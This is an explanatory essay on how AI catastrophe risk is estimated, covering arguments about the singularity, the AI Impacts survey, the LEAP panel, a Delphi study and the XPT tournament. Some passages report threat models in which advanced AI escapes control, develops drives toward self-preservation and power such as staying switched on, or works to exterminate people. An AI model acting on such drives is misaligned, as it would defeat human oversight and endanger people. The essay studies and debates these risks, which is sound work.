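Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a mistake in an argument could make a risk look too high as easily as too low. But when an estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument should raise the estimate. For the same reason, doubt should lower an estimate very close to 100%. They also answer the complaint that no argument can ever be good enough by pointing out that a second argument that does not rely on the first reduces the danger, because both would have to fail.

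Most published estimates of AI risk are well above one in a thousand, so the correction barely changes them. It matters more for confident dismissals. Suppose an argument puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at one in a million. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is about 0.5%. But the 10% is invented, and the result depends on it as much as on the 5%. If it were 0.1%, the total would be about 0.005%. The formula shows that the one-in-a-million estimate is overconfident, but calculating a better one requires the chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, which nobody knows how to measure.

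### Would the growth last?

Thorstad gives arguments of that kind against the singularity, though he does not assign them probabilities or call a singularity impossible. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become many times more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for this. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Many proponents therefore assume that the growth rate itself increases. In a model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

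Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Researchers find the easy ideas first. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies won American approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but for less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If a tenth of a process can't be sped up, the whole process can get at most ten times faster. Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, and factories and power supplies take time to build. Thorstad adds that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather prediction.

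The argument about ideas can support either side. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, yet chips kept improving exponentially because companies spent much more on research. In a singularity, AI would supply the extra effort. To take invented numbers, suppose that every doubling of AI's ability doubles the research effort available but makes the next doubling 1.5 times as hard. Each doubling then takes 1.5/2 = 0.75 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the infinite series takes 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 years. If each doubling is instead three times as hard as the last, each takes 1.5 times as long and progress slows. The disagreement is largely about which case is closer to the truth, and for how long.

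The philosopher David Chalmers argues that increases in intelligence bring at least proportional increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He points out that Alan Turing was only somewhat more capable than an average person, but helped to invent the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it can't show what would happen after many rounds of self-improvement. That is a fair criticism, but it leaves open how far AI might get before growth slowed. In a September 2026 article listed on Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page, Davidson argues, judging by the title, that data bottlenecks would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

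Even if Thorstad is right about the singularity, AI that became ten times better at research and then stalled might still cause a catastrophe.

### Should governments use these numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk from AI should not influence policy. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government that imposes burdens on people has to give reasons those people could accept, and that a probability with no method behind it is not such a reason.

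Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past cases, theory and personal judgement all fail to give a reliable estimate. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution can't show whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects the two, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates based on personal judgement "feelings dressed up as numbers". AI experts and superforecasters disagree widely, and a good record on ordinary events can't show who is right about very rare ones. If one forecaster knew every true probability and another gave the same forecasts but never went below 1%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell them apart by their Brier scores.

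They also suspect the estimates are too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. They give less attention to reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development.

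Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a single percentage can make a guess look like a measurement, but their conclusion about restrictions does not follow so easily. A reader commented under the essay that the risk could be high as well as low, and that good policies should work in either case. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. This is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation, so it needs the same justification that they demand from others.

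Another commenter argued that astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody were going to deflect one, and then work out how much a defence would help, but that AI risk has no such natural baseline. Companies need controllable systems in order to sell them, so they will try to reduce the risk anyway. Two forecasters may therefore give different numbers because they imagine different precautions.

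The economist and journalist Tim Harford has a different complaint, about the usefulness of "P(doom)", slang for the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The term became much more familiar in autumn 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly put his own estimate above 10% within a decade. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) observes that people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation, and that even an accurate prediction may not help anybody decide what to do. He gives the example of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but neglected to ask whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. An exact probability of doom could be just as unhelpful if it left out how the disaster would happen.

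### Comparing the methods

Some methods are better than others at supplying such detail. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of catastrophes that could threaten humanity, from asteroids to pandemics, and rated ten methods of producing them. They asked how well each method uses evidence ("rigour"), how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group could apply it ("accessibility") and how useful its results are. These are their ratings for six of the ten:

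| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees, which map the ways a system could fail | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks, which also map how causes affect each other | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
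| Surveys that average opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

All of the sources on AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's description of the field, at least as it stood in 2020. But the review also shows that estimates can disagree even when they use historical data. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured discussion, such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and revise their estimates after seeing each other's reasons.

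Seth Baum, who directs the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied the same year in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He explains that the probability of an existential catastrophe depends on how severe an event would be. Beard and colleagues set the threshold at the collapse of civilisation, so estimating the risk from nuclear war requires both the chance of war and the chance that civilisation would collapse afterwards. Most of the studies they reviewed did not include the second estimate. For AI, forecasters would likewise need to estimate both the chance that people lose control of a system and what would happen afterwards.

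Baum also noticed that the methods rated highest for quality were the hardest to use, and concluded that there are no shortcuts. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted this trade-off in *Existential Risk Assessment*, but thought that researchers could easily do better on both counts. Many of the researchers they had reviewed had not even set out their reasoning or said how uncertain they were, which would have taken little effort.

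### Acting on uncertain numbers

Baum argues that analysts need to quantify a risk only when the number would affect a decision. If a precaution has no drawbacks, people should take it whatever the probability. But most precautions against AI do have drawbacks, which a government has to weigh against the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable in such cases, because doing nothing is also a choice. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

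Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. If p is the chance of the disaster without the measure, the expected saving is 0.1 × p × $10 trillion, or p × $1 trillion. The measure pays for itself if p is above 1%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if p were lower, even if nobody there has written down a number. Writing it down at least lets other people challenge it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, adds that explicit forecasts let people see who has been right about AI progress.

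Calculations like this can go wrong when the stakes are enormous. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, even a tiny probability of it would justify almost any sacrifice, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn against this reasoning. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, because it depends on estimates they distrust.

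It may help to set the decision thresholds first and then ask which side of them the risk falls on, as a doctoral researcher in risk assessment recommended in a comment on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry. In the example above, someone who thought the probability was between 2% and 20% could approve the measure without narrowing the range, but someone whose range was 0.1% to 20% would have to narrow it before deciding.

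Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, met both situations when he studied whether speeding up science is worthwhile if it also helps people to engineer deadly viruses. Leaving aside the end of civilisation, he calculated that the benefits would outweigh the harm as long as the new dangers raised the world's annual death rate by less than about 0.15 percentage points. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts in the XPT were both well below that, so their disagreement did not affect the answer. It did matter for extinction, where the experts' forecasts implied an annual risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. In one version of the model, using the experts' figures, speeding up science was not worthwhile for anyone who valued the long-term future at more than a hundred years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures,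 a person would have to value the future far more highly to reach that conclusion. Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters.

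## Surveys and expert panels

When there is no historical base rate, researchers can ask experts to estimate probabilities. They have done this through one-off surveys of thousands of AI researchers, a standing panel that answers new questions roughly every month, and a Delphi study. The results show what the respondents believe, but small differences in how a question is worded can change the answers substantially.

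### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts ran the largest of these surveys in October 2023. It wrote to people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. The invitations described the survey only vaguely, so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be especially likely to take part. AI Impacts also offered everyone $50, after a trial in which payment raised the response rate.

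Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the previous survey, in 2022, the 50% date was 2060.

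Three further questions came close to asking about a singularity. The first presented the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. About 300 people judged how likely this argument was to be broadly correct, and their median answer was "about even chance". The median chance of a dramatic speed-up in technological progress was 20% within two years of high-level machine intelligence and 80% within thirty. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions was 10% two years after that milestone and 60% thirty years after it. The medians had barely changed since a similar survey in 2016.

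These forecasts are conditional, because the questions assumed that high-level machine intelligence already existed. Multiplying the 50% chance that it arrives by 2047 by the 20% chance of a speed-up within the following two years gives a 10% chance of both, if the chance of a speed-up does not depend on the date of arrival.

The team asked about extinction in several ways. Each respondent received one of the first three questions below, chosen at random, and nearly all respondents answered the fourth.

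| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The first question, limited to the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that high-level machine intelligence, once it exists, has an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

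The first three questions covered both extinction and a future in which humanity survives but is disempowered, so the 5% that people often quote as the chance of extinction includes both outcomes. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

### How the wording changed the answers

The second question in the table describes a narrower event than the first, since losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction. Its probability should therefore be no higher, yet the median answer was twice as high, perhaps because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The fourth question covers a wider range of bad outcomes and assumes that powerful AI arrives. Both differences should raise the answer, but the mean was lower, at 9%. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad,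 which may have discouraged them from putting a large share on the worst one.

Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Half of the respondents named the years by which machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and their 50% date was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their 50% date was 34 years away.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but the same chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ by 69 years. One possible reason is that respondents asked about occupations first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them think of practical obstacles.

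An experiment run alongside the XPT found a much larger effect. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed college graduates, mostly from the UK and US, according to an account it wrote with Bridget Williams. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of unlikely events such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first median is 750,000 times the second. In the journal version of their paper, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the gap as nearly six orders of magnitude, though they say the question was about risk from AI.

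Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write "1%" because it looks like a very small percentage, but would probably not write "1 in 100" next to a list of rare accidents. The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which caused the drop. Showing the same examples to both groups would separate the two effects.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to experts. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on its announcement of the XPT results, thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a much weaker effect would still matter, since if the change of format lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of only a thousand, a 1% risk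 would become 1 in 100,000.

In the AI Impacts data, respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. This is some evidence against the idea that practice in thinking about rare events lowers such estimates. The evidence is weak, because people who already worry about AI risk may think about it more.

AI Impacts does not seem to have run a later round. Its blog has a December 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 data and October 2025 answers to questions about the method. The survey therefore records opinion from 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old.

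### Why experts disagree

Individual experts differ far more than these medians do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. To find out why experts disagree, Field asked 111 of them how strongly they agreed with nine statements, drawn from the main objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers.

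The answers fell into two clusters. In one, experts regarded AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn it off if it behaved badly, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. In the other, experts regarded advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation and power. A disagreement over P(doom) may therefore be a disagreement about whether advanced AI will be a tool or an agent, and asking both sides for more precise percentages would not settle it.

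About 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since these add up to 120%, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% could reasonably be concerned about it and also think that people who say 50% are overstating it, so neither figure can be used as an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

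Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety research. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that explaining such concepts would help to communicate the risks. But the correlation might exist because people who are already worried choose to read about safety.

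The sample is too small and uneven to decide the matter. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors from one large AI conference, and about 10% replied. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the respondents, or about ten people at most, and most of these researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that Field belonged to.

### A panel that keeps answering

The Forecasting Research Institute began LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. According to Murphy and colleagues, the panel has more than 300 experts, including 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. It also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute weights to match the US population. Each survey, or "wave", has a theme, and panellists explain their forecasts in writing. Because the same people keep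 answering, the institute can see whether their opinions have changed and, as events unfold, whose forecasts were right.

In an early result from Murphy and colleagues, individual experts disagreed widely about AI progress, but their professions explained little of the disagreement. This goes against the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI and people in the industry are enthusiastic. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between the different kinds of expert showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

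Wave 8, in April and May 2026, included a question about when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional better than 90% of their colleagues in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

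The 2050 date is thus conditional on AGI arriving this century. The overall chance of AGI is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065, so it passes 50% between those years. The calculation is approximate because it combines the median answers to two separate questions.

Panellists also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, a technology of the century such as electricity, and 24% to level 9, a technology of the millennium such as agriculture. They gave 11% to level 10, which Silver compares with the rise of humans and which is probably the closest level to a singularity. Among panellists who had also answered the question nine months earlier, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

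### LEAP's forecasts of harm

Wave 9, in May and June 2026, dealt with risk. The median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the experts for the same probabilities under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

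| Catastrophe caused by AI by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is over twelve. A plausible explanation is that if progress is slow before 2030, AI would have little power to kill hundreds of millions of people by then, but could have caught up by 2050. The 2030 ratio also depends heavily on rounding, and would be ten if 0.08% were rounded to 0.1%.

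Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk by the same factor either. A world with rapid progress might differ from a slow one in other ways, such as a fiercer race between companies or states, and forecasters may have allowed for this in their answers. They did argue that speed itself matters, because faster progress leaves politicians and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

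The institute also calculated what share of each expert's total estimate of catastrophic risk came from AI, then took the median of those shares. For risk up to 2100, the median was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow scenario.

Respondents thought smaller disasters were far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%. Experts gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035, which implies an overall chance of about 0.62 × 0.5 = 31% by that year. The causes they most often expected were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

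Experts also forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. These forecasts estimate the size of the harm and suggest how much AI might add to it, and anyone can compare them with the FBI's yearly reports.

On another question, experts gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count because the question covered only initial releases, and Anthropic had already released both models.

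### The dispute over the three scenarios

LEAP's earlier question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 drew two objections. One was that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and could produce a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Household robots in some modern homes could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Someone who expected much less had no suitable option, and the label "slow" may have encouraged people to treat this scenario as the minimum. One of the researchers replied that panellists only had to pick the closest match, so "slow" also covered slower futures, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. He agreed that the report should make the "best match" wording clear.

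The other objection was that the 23% for rapid progress was a predicted share of the panel, not a probability. Suppose one expert sees a 23% chance of an unmistakable singularity by 2030, in which case the whole panel would choose "rapid", and a 77% chance of very little progress, in which case nobody would. That expert's expected share is 23%. A second expert is certain that progress will be middling and that 23% of the panel will still call it rapid. Both could answer 23%, although the second thinks a singularity by 2030 is impossible.

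The institute had corrected its report by early December 2025. The Wave 9 figures do not have this fault, because panellists gave the probability of a catastrophe directly. However, the figures depend on the scenarios, and they include no forecast for a world in which AI stalls in 2027.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

LEAP's panellists answer separately, whereas Beard and colleagues had favoured methods in which experts respond to each other's reasons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues used such a method with 272 experts from 37 countries in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts included professors, government policymakers, staff of the Korean and UK AI safety institutes, and people who manage AI risks at financial firms, according to the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

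The experts gave their first answers in September 2025 and could include their reasons. In October they saw charts of the group's answers and the reasons given, all without names, and could change their own answers. They did the same in November, and 214 experts completed all three rounds. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and reading other people's reasons can reveal that two experts disagreed only because they understood a term differently.

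The researchers took their 24 risks from a catalogue that includes risks from loss of privacy to AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or less tangible harm on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

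The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These four were among the most severe:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
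|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm as well as inequality and unemployment, and none of the 24 fell below 5%. The reductions are hard to interpret because the researchers described the mitigations only briefly, so each expert may have imagined different policies.

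These probabilities are far higher than LEAP's 0.3% for 2030, mostly because LEAP's event would kill about 800 million people. But the difference in definitions may not explain the whole gap. LEAP's experts gave the smaller disaster, which needed only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, a 62% chance of happening by 2050. They also gave a one-in-four chance that, if it happened by then, it would happen by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi panel gave higher probabilities to several single risks with a much higher threshold for deaths. Its figures may also be higher because its experts could count intangible harms and gradual losses, and because the study reports means instead of medians.

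The risks also should not be combined as if they were independent, because they overlap. A biological weapon designed with AI, for example, belongs under both of the first two rows of the table. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe and that the risks are probably correlated.

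After three rounds of discussion, experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record. They agreed much more about who was most exposed (users and the public) and who should act (governments and the developers of general-purpose AI).

The ranking changed when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by worry but only twentieth by severity. The experts may have considered harms that the severity scale left out, or judged risks outside their own field by how familiar they sounded.

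### Who answers, and who can check

People who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. In the AI Impacts survey, 47% of the people who answered the first extinction question put the probability at 10% or more. If the 85% who did not respond would all have put it lower, the true share among everyone invited would be 0.15 × 47%, or about 7%. If they would all have put it at 10% or more, the share would be about 92%. The true share is very unlikely to be near either extreme. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so activists on the subject probably did not dominate the sample. Still, with a 15% response rate, the error could be considerable.

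Self-selection can be much stronger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk from AI, which probably explains much of the gap, although the question was worded slightly differently and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023.

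The Delphi study falls between the two. Its organisers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' referrals, and 163 of them took part. They recruited the other participants through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. The experts also rated only risks in their own specialities, and people who choose to study a danger may think it unusually serious. However, someone with no knowledge of cyberattacks, for example, could hardly judge how likely a catastrophic one is.

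Survey respondents also have little incentive to be accurate, because nobody can score an answer about 2100 for decades. Knowing how AI works is a different skill from forecasting, and respondents to a one-off survey may never learn how accurate they were. LEAP can at least check its members' forecasts on nearer-term questions. In an earlier wave, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 on a test of hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though scores may fall again as the test's problems change.

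One such miss suggests that the experts may underestimate how fast AI will progress, though it does not show that their estimates of catastrophe are wrong. Underestimating progress could matter because the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5% instead of 2% if progress up to 2030 is rapid.

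## Tournaments and structured disagreement

Survey respondents rarely have to defend their estimates to someone who disagrees. In the XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risks, superforecasters and specialists argued with each other for four months, and the organisers rewarded them for being persuasive as well as accurate, but the two groups' forecasts hardly changed. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a smaller group to find out why.

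### How the tournament worked

An ordinary tournament rewards forecasters for accuracy once the outcomes are known. Shortly before the XPT, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this works poorly for existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-run events that help predict long-run outcomes are hard to find.

The XPT had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar's account of the AI results, written with the institute, swaps the two numbers, but it also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been 89 superforecasters, not 80. The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risks in general.

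The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then joined teams that mixed the two, and finally saw what another team had concluded. They could revise their forecasts along the way, and each team wrote a summary of its members' main arguments. The organisers asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions.

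The institute rewarded accurate forecasts of near-term events and gave prizes for good explanations. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so a tournament might push forecasts of it down. The institute partly dealt with this problem by rewarding participants for predicting one another's answers for the years after 2030. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses the problem in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* and concludes that the rewards did not explain the results.

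### What the two groups forecast

These are the median forecasts for AI when the tournament closed on 31 October 2022:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of humanity killed) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (under 5,000 survivors) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
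| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

About 30 AI experts answered. Their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction was about eight times as high. The groups differed less on how likely a catastrophe was to lead to extinction. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate gives a chance of about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity.

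The teams' written arguments covered both steps. Sceptics thought that people would keep AI away from critical systems because giving it control would look risky. Others expected people to hand over control because AI would be so much more efficient. On extinction, sceptics argued that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill the millions of people who live in remote places. Their opponents listed possible methods, such as biological weapons and attacks on supply chains, and added that an AI might improve itself until it found a method that worked.

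Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance, almost twice the figure for AI. But they thought AI was more likely to cause extinction, at 0.38% compared with 0.074% for nuclear weapons, perhaps because an AI, unlike a nuclear war, could hunt down survivors. When the institute asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. After the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they imagined spending $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on these risks. They may have thought that AI risk was smaller than nuclear risk but more neglected.

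Superforecasters might have given low figures only because they expected AGI to arrive late. To test this, a survey after the tournament asked about the risk of extinction if AGI arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the world as profoundly. It also asked about "transformative AI", using as its criterion a year in which world output was more than 15% above its previous peak.

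| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI (same people's tournament forecasts) | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI, but the experts' estimate was still six times as high. Part of the increase may be due to the questions' wording. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, whereas the later one was about "the probability of human extinction", with no cause specified. In the tournament, the median superforecaster had already put the probability of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%.

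All these forecasts predate ChatGPT. Alexander noted that the Metaculus estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% in the year after the tournament began. If superforecasters had raised their estimate in proportion, it would have gone from 2.13% to about 5%. But when the institute asked some participants again in spring 2023, most had not changed their minds. In 2026, LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, which is between the estimates of the XPT's two groups. LEAP recruited different people, so this does not show that experts have become less worried.

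### Reciprocal scoring

For its long-range questions, the XPT scored participants against other people's answers instead of the true outcomes. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The closer these predictions were to what those groups actually said, the better the participant's reciprocal score.

Suppose the median superforecaster says 2% and the median expert says 12%. Ana predicted medians of 3% and 10%, so her errors total three percentage points. Ben predicted 10% and 20%, so his total sixteen. On this simplified version of the rule, Ana does better than Ben even if she herself thinks the risk is 40%.

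Reciprocal scoring is based on the idea that careful people will tend towards the answer the evidence supports, so predicting their forecasts requires working out that answer. People who predict others' forecasts well also tend to be accurate about near-term events. Nobody knows whether that holds for forecasts about 2100. If most careful people share a mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards whoever predicts the mistake.

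In both groups, the participants with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. This is how the top fifth compared with everyone else in the forecasts for 2100:

| Group | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

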